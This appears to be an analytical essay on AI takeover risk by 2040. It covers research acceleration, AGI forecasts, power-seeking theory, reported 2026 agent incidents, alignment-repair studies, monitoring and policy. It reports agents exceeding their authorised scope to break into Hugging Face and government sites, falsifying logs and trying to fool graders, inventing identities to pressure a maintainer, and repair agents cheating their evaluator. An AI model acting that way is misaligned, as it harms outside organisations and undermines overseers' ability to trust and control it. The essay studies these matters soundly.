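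Chan and colleagues also calculate that if AI did all of the research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, provided the return stayed within their range and nothing else got in the way. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

### Experiments, chips and electricity

A shortage of computing power probably would get in the way. AI research uses an enormous amount of it before anyone trains the final model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other work that never directly became part of a product. A company that suddenly had millions of artificial researchers would still have the same number of chips for their experiments.

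How much this matters depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if researchers need ever larger experiments as the best models grow. It might if small experiments are informative enough. Companies have data that could settle this, but they publish very little of it.

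New algorithms may also be of little use without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models (about 2.5-fold a year) than for small ones (about 1.5-fold). In an extreme case, AI researchers could discover excellent methods and then have to wait for data centres large enough to use them.

The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Fourteen more years at that rate would multiply it by about 18 million, which no supply of electricity or money could support. Growth in computing must therefore slow well before 2040, and the best chance of a rapid takeoff may come before that slowdown. Local opposition is already causing problems for data centre builders. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

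More capable AI can earn money that helps relax some of these limits. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models this second loop, in which higher output pays for further research, alongside the technical one. Together, the two loops can make growth explosive even when neither is strong enough alone. But the economic loop depends on factories and construction, so it takes years, while a software improvement takes days or weeks.

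Other limits have less to do with hardware. A long training run can take three months or more, regardless of the researchers' skill. Some improvements are limited, since code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. Chan and colleagues also expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. Models can practise mathematics and programming on problems they generate themselves, because a computer can check the answers, but biological experiments and military plans are much harder to check this way.

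### What happened in 2026

AI's share of research has risen very quickly. Anthropic publishes an index of the research and development work that its models complete with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that the index rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic's own models made these ratings. AI's share of the company's approved code also rose, from a few per cent at the start of 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

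Neither number measures speed. If people's hours were the only limit and AI did 26% of the work instantly, the remaining 74% would take 74% of the original time, so the company would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the remaining work, or smaller, because chips and experiments also limit the pace. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace.

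*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside estimate from METR, which by November judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. This doesn't flatly contradict Anthropic's statement, since the range includes values well below two and two months had passed since the statement. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who wrote *AI 2027*, calculated that if METR was right, events were running about five months ahead of that scenario.

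An explosion requires each improvement to bring about a larger one. Good coding tools could double a company's pace once without leading to any further acceleration. Chan and colleagues wrote in September that AI had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but they thought that newer systems were probably approaching it.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test of decisions about what to do next in a research project. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Many sceptics expected AI to lack this kind of judgement for longest. But Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Even a few such tasks could delay the rest of the work.

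The evidence from 2026 supports the view that AI progress is accelerating, but it leaves open whether the acceleration will sustain itself. That uncertainty matters less for a forecast of 2040 than for one of 2028. Even if the acceleration does not sustain itself, AI could become far more capable over fourteen years, provided that current methods can get that far.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and long led AI research at Meta, thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to a September 2026 report in the French magazine *Alliancy*.

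LeCun also argues that text leaves out much about the physical world, because writers assume readers already know that cups fall and water spills. He has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data by sight as a large language model gets from all its text. The child understands ordinary physical situations that the model has encountered only in text. He also argues that a system which produces one word after another has no proper model of what its actions will cause, and so can't really plan.

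He also argues that errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and can't recover, it gets through 100 steps only 37% of the time and through 1,000 steps almost never. Later progress has weakened this argument. METR's estimate of the best horizon rose about ninetyfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which could not have happened if models had kept making errors that often and been unable to correct them. Agents can run their code, see that it fails and try again.

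The argument about data has held up better. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs, and they think a runaway acceleration is more likely in the narrow ones. Recent results show a similar split. Zvi's newsletter *AI #196*, from late November 2026, reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in a form that a computer can check. The same issue described AI as still remarkably bad at writing. If the proof holds up, it is an astonishing achievement, but it is weak evidence that AI can do broader work such as running a power station.

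LeCun's objection is also limited to language models. He thinks human-level AI is possible, and he has spent years on a different design that learns from video and other sensory data to predict how the world changes. If he is right, progress by 2040 depends on somebody making that design or another one work. Language models that are very good at AI research might help find such a design, even if they could never reach human level themselves.

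### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Forecasters often give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, but they rarely agree on the details. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reviewed the forecasting methods and found that different definitions explain part of the disagreement. Even people who share a definition, an employer and the same data reach very different conclusions.

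The earliest dates below cover only AI research. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) estimated the probability of AI that could build its own successor without human involvement, and said he reached his conclusion reluctantly. The latest dates come from a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. The table also includes forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and from the expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict.

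| Source | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI could build its own successor with no human involvement | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A system passes a fixed set of tests, which in the harder version include robotics | August 2028; October 2032 for the harder version |
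| FRI panel, spring 2026 | AI does better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; median of 2050 if it happens by then |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median of 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median of 2116 |

The last two rows come from the same survey, yet they differ by 69 years. This is odd, because one would expect machines that could do every task better than people to automate all labour fairly soon afterwards. Sarma and colleagues note that full automation also requires the economy to adopt the machines, and that wording alone can move such answers by ten to fifteen years. Both medians are also much earlier than they were a year before, the first by 13 years and the second by 48. The respondents answered before AI agents came into wide use.

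The FRI figures need converting before they can be compared with the others. The median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert gives an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, rather than the 50% a reader might infer from the median alone. The chance by 2040 has to be lower. FRI's two figures aren't enough to calculate how much lower, but if the 40% were spread evenly over the years from 2027 to 2050, about 23% would fall before the end of 2040.

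The forecasts at the top of the table have changed quickly. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, he gave a 50% chance that the more demanding superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, he and all his co-authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%.

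These models also rely heavily on judgement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo had earlier cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because a new AI model impressed him. The three forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. This measure is closer to what they want to predict, but the estimates behind it are also uncertain.

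### From AGI to the ability to take over

An AI could reach any of these milestones and still be unable to take over the planet. None of the world's many millions of skilled professionals could overthrow a government alone, and an AI that matches one of them is no more able. Having large numbers of such AIs would change this to some extent. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at research, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on the computers it has today. But large countries also have millions of highly educated people who work together, and they have never come close to ruling everyone else.

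A takeover would probably require AI far more capable than human experts, or AI about as capable as them that already runs much of the economy. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats full automation of coding and superintelligence as separate milestones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said AI might move against humanity in 2030 at the earliest, once it no longer needed people.

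The length of this second stage is at least as uncertain as the date of AGI. A strong self-improvement loop might take AI from expert level to superintelligence within a year or two. If progress depends mainly on new chips, physical experiments and people's willingness to hand over work, the stage could take decades. AGI in 2028 would leave twelve years before the end of 2040. If AGI arrived in 2038, a takeover by 2040 would require nearly every later step to go very fast.

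## Would AI systems try to take control?

Someone could order a capable AI system to seize power, and the order would explain why it tried. It is much harder to say whether a system would try without being asked. The worry that it might comes from an argument about goals that is older than today's language models, and both sides of the debate can cite several incidents from the summer of 2026 as evidence.

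In this debate, an AI system "wants" an outcome if it reliably acts to bring it about and tries another way when the first one fails, whether or not it feels anything.

### How a score could turn into a motive

Reinforcement learning tends to produce persistent agents, because an agent that keeps trying new approaches on long, difficult tasks scores better than one that gives up. Developers welcome this persistence because customers pay for finished work.

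But as the coin experiment showed, we can't tell from the scores which goal the agent is persistently pursuing. A more capable system could end up aiming to pass the check, whether or not it did the job the check is meant to test.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same means. Bostrom later called this *instrumental convergence*. More money, computers and knowledge would help a system achieve almost any aim, and being switched off would almost always hinder it. A system also has a reason to resist retraining, since a version with new aims would stop pursuing the present ones. People own most of the money and computers and control the off switch, so they are an obstacle to such a system.

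This argument shows that power would be useful to such a system, but not that the system would try to take it. Stealing computing power is risky, and a well-behaved system gets a lot of it from its owners. A system that only wants to book a flight would gain almost nothing from a stolen data centre and could lose everything if somebody noticed. The argument is much stronger for a system that can always use more resources, cares about the distant future and is powerful enough to expect to succeed. If developers only ever built systems with small, short-lived aims, most of the argument would not apply to them. But agents that could run a business or a research programme for months would be worth a lot of money, and they are harder to build without something like a long-range aim.

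### What the theorems prove

Alexander Turner and his colleagues turned part of this argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They model the world as a set of states. In each state an agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state, and a reward function assigns a reward to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward over time. They define the power of a state, roughly, as the reward an optimal agent could expect when starting there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

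Suppose, for example, that an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to permanent shutdown. The right path leads to a room with three doors, each opening onto a different state where the agent could stay for good. Give each of the four final states a random value between 0 and 1. The best of n such values averages n/(n+1), so the room has a power of 3/4, while shutdown has a power of 1/2. Each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest value, so going right is optimal three times out of four. With 99 doors, shutdown would be optimal only one time in a hundred.

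The values don't have to be random. If any four different values are shuffled among the four states in all 24 possible ways, the highest value will be behind one of the doors in 18 of them. The theorems generalise this kind of counting. If one choice gives the agent all the options that another would, or equivalent ones, and perhaps more, then at least as many of the shuffled reward functions favour the first choice as favour the second.

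So nobody would have to program in a desire for survival. In worlds with this kind of symmetry, an ideal agent avoids shutdown under most reward functions because shutdown is only one of many options.

However, the counting treats all the shuffled goals alike, and training does not pick goals at random. Developers work hard to produce systems that accept shutdown, and how well they succeed affects which goals a system ends up with. The theorems also concern optimal agents. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, extends the results to agents that always come within a fixed margin of the best possible reward, but no language model is guaranteed to do so, and it isn't clear that language models maximise any fixed reward.

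"Power", as these theorems use the term, can also be harmless. An agent that avoids shutdown so it can choose between three doors has not taken anything from anyone. More power is not always better, even for an ideal agent. An appendix to the 2019 paper gives a counterexample in which gaining power is a detour, much as a law degree allows many careers but delays someone who already knows she wants to be a violinist.

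Given the theorems, it would be unsurprising if a certain kind of agent had a motive to seek power. The theorems cannot show whether companies are building such agents, which is why the incidents of 2026 attracted so much attention.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the test programs have an unintended flaw: they cannot be broken into through the specified weakness.

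OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and set up a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other people, and gained deep access to its systems. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its usual filters against hacking.

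The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours, those on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper about the benchmark and concluded that a grader would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to fool the grader. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, and only secondarily to find correct answers. OpenAI had never set up the check they were worried about, so they could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

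METR had AI systems classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason the agent gave | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

Many agents had several reasons, and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

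The agents often recognised that they were not allowed to do this. One wrote in its chain of thought, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Agents occasionally acted on ethical objections. One vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering. But when METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, it found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone.

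At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify some entries in small tests. The reason they gave was always to fool the grader. METR found only rare and weak signs that any of them wanted to hide from people.

Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs or make their own tasks impossible, so that the others could learn something. An agent that valued its own survival above all else would not do this. However, the group as a whole acquired credentials, internet access and new recruits, and Omohundro's argument applies equally to an aim that many copies share. Checking only whether individual agents try to preserve themselves could therefore miss a group that is gaining power.

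The details may be unreliable. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but the transcripts were far too long for them to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack, so METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Anthropic's breaches and AISI's 122 runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. These systems belonged to three organisations in all. In the tests, the model was told to find a flag in a fictional company's network and that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied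 the test environment. The models ran without the filters that protect the public versions, but had been through their normal safety training.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the model attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

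In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. To do this it needed an account, which required an email address, which it thought required a phone number, and at one point it tried to get money to pay for the number. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, since presumably nobody had trained the model to seek a phone number. Early in the run it had written that such an attack would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

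An unreleased research model carried out the remaining breach. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it identified the company as real.

Anthropic concludes that none of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion. The conclusion fits Mythos 5 and the research model fairly well, but not Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic also finds it encouraging that its newest model was the one that stopped, but admits that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

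Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43 break-ins. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower, because few users tell an agent to hack something and then misinform it about whether the targets are real.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a higher rate under looser conditions. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, had switched off the developers' filters, and had not told the agents what they must not do online. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 did this in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The other five models did not do it in any of their 44 combined runs.

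In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI says the evidence so far is mixed on when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

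Out-Law reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the companies' products. That does not easily explain AISI's case, because AISI is a government body and discovered the behaviour when its own security team noticed unusual data leaving its network. METR has also collected 44 cases in which leading companies' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results, according to The Decoder.

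### Early power-seeking, or cheating on a test?

These may have been early cases of power-seeking, since the agents gathered credentials, recruited helpers, falsified records and invented people without being asked, all for a trivial aim. They may also have been cases of cheating on badly designed tests, since the agents had instructions to hack, often had no legitimate way to succeed, and were trying to get a score rather than control of a server.

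The cheating account seems to explain the agents' motives better, including their interest in the scorer, their willingness to end their own runs and their lack of effort to hide from people. But this is only partly reassuring. Omohundro predicted that a system with a modest aim will gather power when power helps, even if it doesn't value power for its own sake. The agents did more or less that, though their aim happened to be small and ended with the task.

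A system that might attempt a takeover would have to go further, by continuing to gather access when its task no longer required it or by resisting people's attempts to stop it. METR could not determine whether the Hugging Face agents would have done so, because the agreed scope of its investigation excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training.

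Researchers could run fairly simple experiments that give the same models solvable tasks with clear limits, though these would help only if the models did not recognise them as tests. The faulty tests would explain most of the earlier break-ins if the break-ins then stopped, but not if they continued at a similar rate. AISI's runs with usable instructions are already slight evidence against the faulty tests being the main explanation.

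Researchers could learn more by telling an agent halfway through a test that it had passed, then leaving it running with the access it had stolen. An agent that was only cheating would have no further use for that access. If it kept the credentials for later or looked for more, trying to score well could no longer explain its behaviour. Researchers could also give an agent a way to prevent its own shutdown that did not affect its score, and see whether the agent used it.

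METR's classifiers found a general interest in infrastructure and credentials in 66 of 100 agents. This is the closest thing to such evidence so far, but it is weak because those agents still had unfinished tasks and could reasonably expect more access to help. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and study their training data. For the Hugging Face attack, this would require OpenAI's cooperation, since the company has deactivated the internal model behind most of it.

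### LeCun's objection about motive

LeCun thinks people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with ambition. In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, which AI systems have not gone through. Our ancestors lived in groups where high rank brought food and mates, so natural selection favored those who sought it. LeCun often adds that orangutans are nearly as clever as chimpanzees but live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating one another, and that the people who seek political power are rarely the cleverest.

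This objection is stronger against films about resentful robots than against Omohundro's argument, which does not assume that an AI wants dominance. In Russell's standard example, a robot told to fetch the coffee has no ambition, but it has a reason to stop people from switching it off because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. The Hugging Face agents broke into a company without any evolutionary history of dominance.

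Language models also learn from enormous amounts of text written by people who do have that history. A model trained on many stories about rebellion and intrigue might imitate them in the wrong circumstances, although its training text presumably also includes many stories about loyal servants.

LeCun's more practical answer to Russell is that only very foolish engineers would build a superintelligent coffee robot without safeguards, and that developers would notice the fault in early versions and correct it. He favours systems that search for actions that satisfy both the assigned goal and a set of built-in constraints. If he is right, it doesn't matter much that some goals give an AI reason to seek power, because developers will find the bad ones and train them away. His view of AI motives therefore depends largely on a claim about engineering, which researchers can test.

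### Repairing ten failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported one such test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They had AI agents look for ways to repair other AI models. They chose ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reward hacking and power-seeking, and a small open model for each.

For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. It then saw its score and the other agents' results and tried again. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the small model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following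 instructions.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model behaved well 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method had closed half of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results from three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For deception the figure was 85%, compared with an average of 20% for methods from experienced human researchers. The comparison was not fair, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

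The repairs also worked in new settings. All ten improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Most reduced bad behaviour in automated audits, in which an AI model stages conversations designed to provoke such behaviour. The repairs still worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original.

This supports LeCun's optimism. One of the ten failures was power-seeking, and the agents could reduce it with standard methods, mostly by training the model on pairs of better and worse answers. If bad tendencies were deeply rooted in every trained system, half an hour of training would be unlikely to remove so much of them.

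### Would the repairs carry over to stronger models?

Most of the models in the study had between two and four billion adjustable weights, and the largest had seven billion. Even a model 4.7 times as large as one of these is far smaller than the leading systems. Power-seeking in a small model is also simple, because the model just picks a harmful or underhanded action for an unnecessary advantage, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a plan for days. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that failures of that kind may only show up in long runs, which would make each attempted repair slow and expensive, so alignment might improve more slowly than ability.

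In another experiment, much closer to the case that matters, they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, using some 2,400 training examples, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. So a weaker model can apparently do much of the work of aligning a stronger one, at least for failures that people already know how to measure.

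That last condition is important because an automated researcher can only improve a score that exists, and nobody has a benchmark for a failure that has never appeared. Chen and colleagues first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized". They also didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious omission, because reinforcement learning is the stage that rewards persistence, and excessive persistence was the problem in all the summer's incidents. The models that Anthropic and AISI tested had already been through safety training, and some of them still broke into real systems or deceived real people.

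The repairers had a similar problem. The study's monitor caught an agent cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a researcher more determined to get a high score might manipulate the evaluation itself.

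*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues, explains why people might miss the errors in such work. If AI agents optimise their research to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at catching. AI systems also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, and may offer arguments that no human can evaluate. Copies of a model share the same weights and training, so a second copy checking the first one's work may only repeat its errors. These problems are less severe where a benchmark can show whether a repair has worked, and much more severe for questions such as whether a model is hiding what it knows.

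The two Claude models were also close in capability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scores 158, a gap of roughly seven weeks at the recent rate of about 14 points a year. People trying to align a superintelligence directly would face a far larger gap, so many researchers hope to go in small steps, with each generation of AI helping to align the next. If the pace did not change, there would be about a hundred two-point steps between now and the end of 2040. At each step, people could find and correct a hidden fault, but any fault they missed could pass into a more capable system.

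## Could people notice and stop a takeover in time?

Hidden faults matter less if people catch them early. To stop a takeover, people would have to notice it, decide to intervene, and still be able to do so. Nobody has had to do this yet, so the evidence comes from much smaller failures.

### Twelve weeks to report a break-in

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that the company's public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The site refused some of its requests, but the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and created a small test file. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the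 agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. But the response took much longer than one would hope. The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The break-in happened early on 19 June, which was still 18 June in the United States.

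| Event | Date | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm that the weakness exists | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |
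| Albanese tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack in July had prompted it to search its old records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government's own systems missed the breach, and that Albanese said investigators would examine why. After finding the breach, OpenAI took four weeks to email an address for tip-offs from the public. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

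Kwon also called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). A more skilful agent that hid its actions would presumably have been harder to find.

However, OpenAI seems to have become much faster at noticing and reporting hacks. Kwon said the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. As a result, OpenAI told the state government of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is the company's own testimony about a hack it caught, so we can't tell from it how many others the alarm misses.

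### Monitoring what agents write and do

OpenAI's search covered billions of agent runs. A person who read one run a minute without a break would need about 1,900 years to read a billion, so AI has to do most of the reading. Typically, a second AI model monitors an agent's actions and chain of thought, and alerts a person if it finds something suspicious.

The chain of thought is useful to a monitor because an agent often writes down what it intends before it acts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly that they lacked permission. But a monitor can use this reasoning only if it is readable and reflects what the agent will do. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that, according to advocates of regulation, newer systems work more autonomously and are less transparent about their reasoning.

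Developers can also monitor what agents do, regardless of what the agents write. An agent that copies itself to a rented server has to send a lot of data there, and software can flag the transfer. This monitoring has gaps too. In a pilot review in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

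### What the companies decided

Once people notice a problem, someone has to decide to give up something, such as revenue or a lead over competitors. OpenAI made such a decision in September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the company paused training of its most capable models and resumed it 11 days later, on 1 October.

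During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the flaws and blocked internet access for models in training. It wrote that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That leaves open whether a more determined agent could find one. In late September, OpenAI also held back a version of its Astra model that had failed safety evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*.

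Anthropic has slowed down without a particular incident prompting it. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

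These pauses are short. At the recent rate of progress, even a complete six-week stop would reduce gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index by only about 1.6 points. Still, companies give something up when they pause, and a company that has paused once may find it easier to pause again.

Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He thinks voluntary action is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the law he therefore wants for the leading developers. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new leading model or using it internally, since a dangerous system could do harm before anyone released it. Regulators could block training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access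 as employees, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.

He also proposes slowing self-improvement by barring companies from using a much more capable model to help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. The Medicare case is a rough test of this idea. If a new model had committed a similar breach on its first day, and OpenAI had again taken 54 days to find it, a 60-day wait would have been just long enough. But OpenAI was searching only because of another incident, and a fault that the model hid well could easily go unnoticed until after the wait ended.

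A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Applying such limits would require someone to measure how far a system exceeded human ability, which would be hardest for the most capable systems.

Neither proposal would stop development. Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to develop advanced AI first. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the broader strategy of leading by example. By competing at the frontier to show that careful development is possible, Anthropic encourages other companies to copy its precautions, but also to race towards superintelligence. Zvi thinks Anthropic's precautions are still far from adequate, which would mean that the benefit of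 other companies copying them does not justify the added racing.

### What governments decided

US President Donald Trump prefers to leave most of these decisions to the companies. In September 2026 he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, who agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and objected to anything that could hinder an industry he considers critical to global competition and the American stock market. He has also signed executive orders to limit regulation by individual states. Under another voluntary arrangement, developers let US intelligence agencies examine leading models before release, according to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State.

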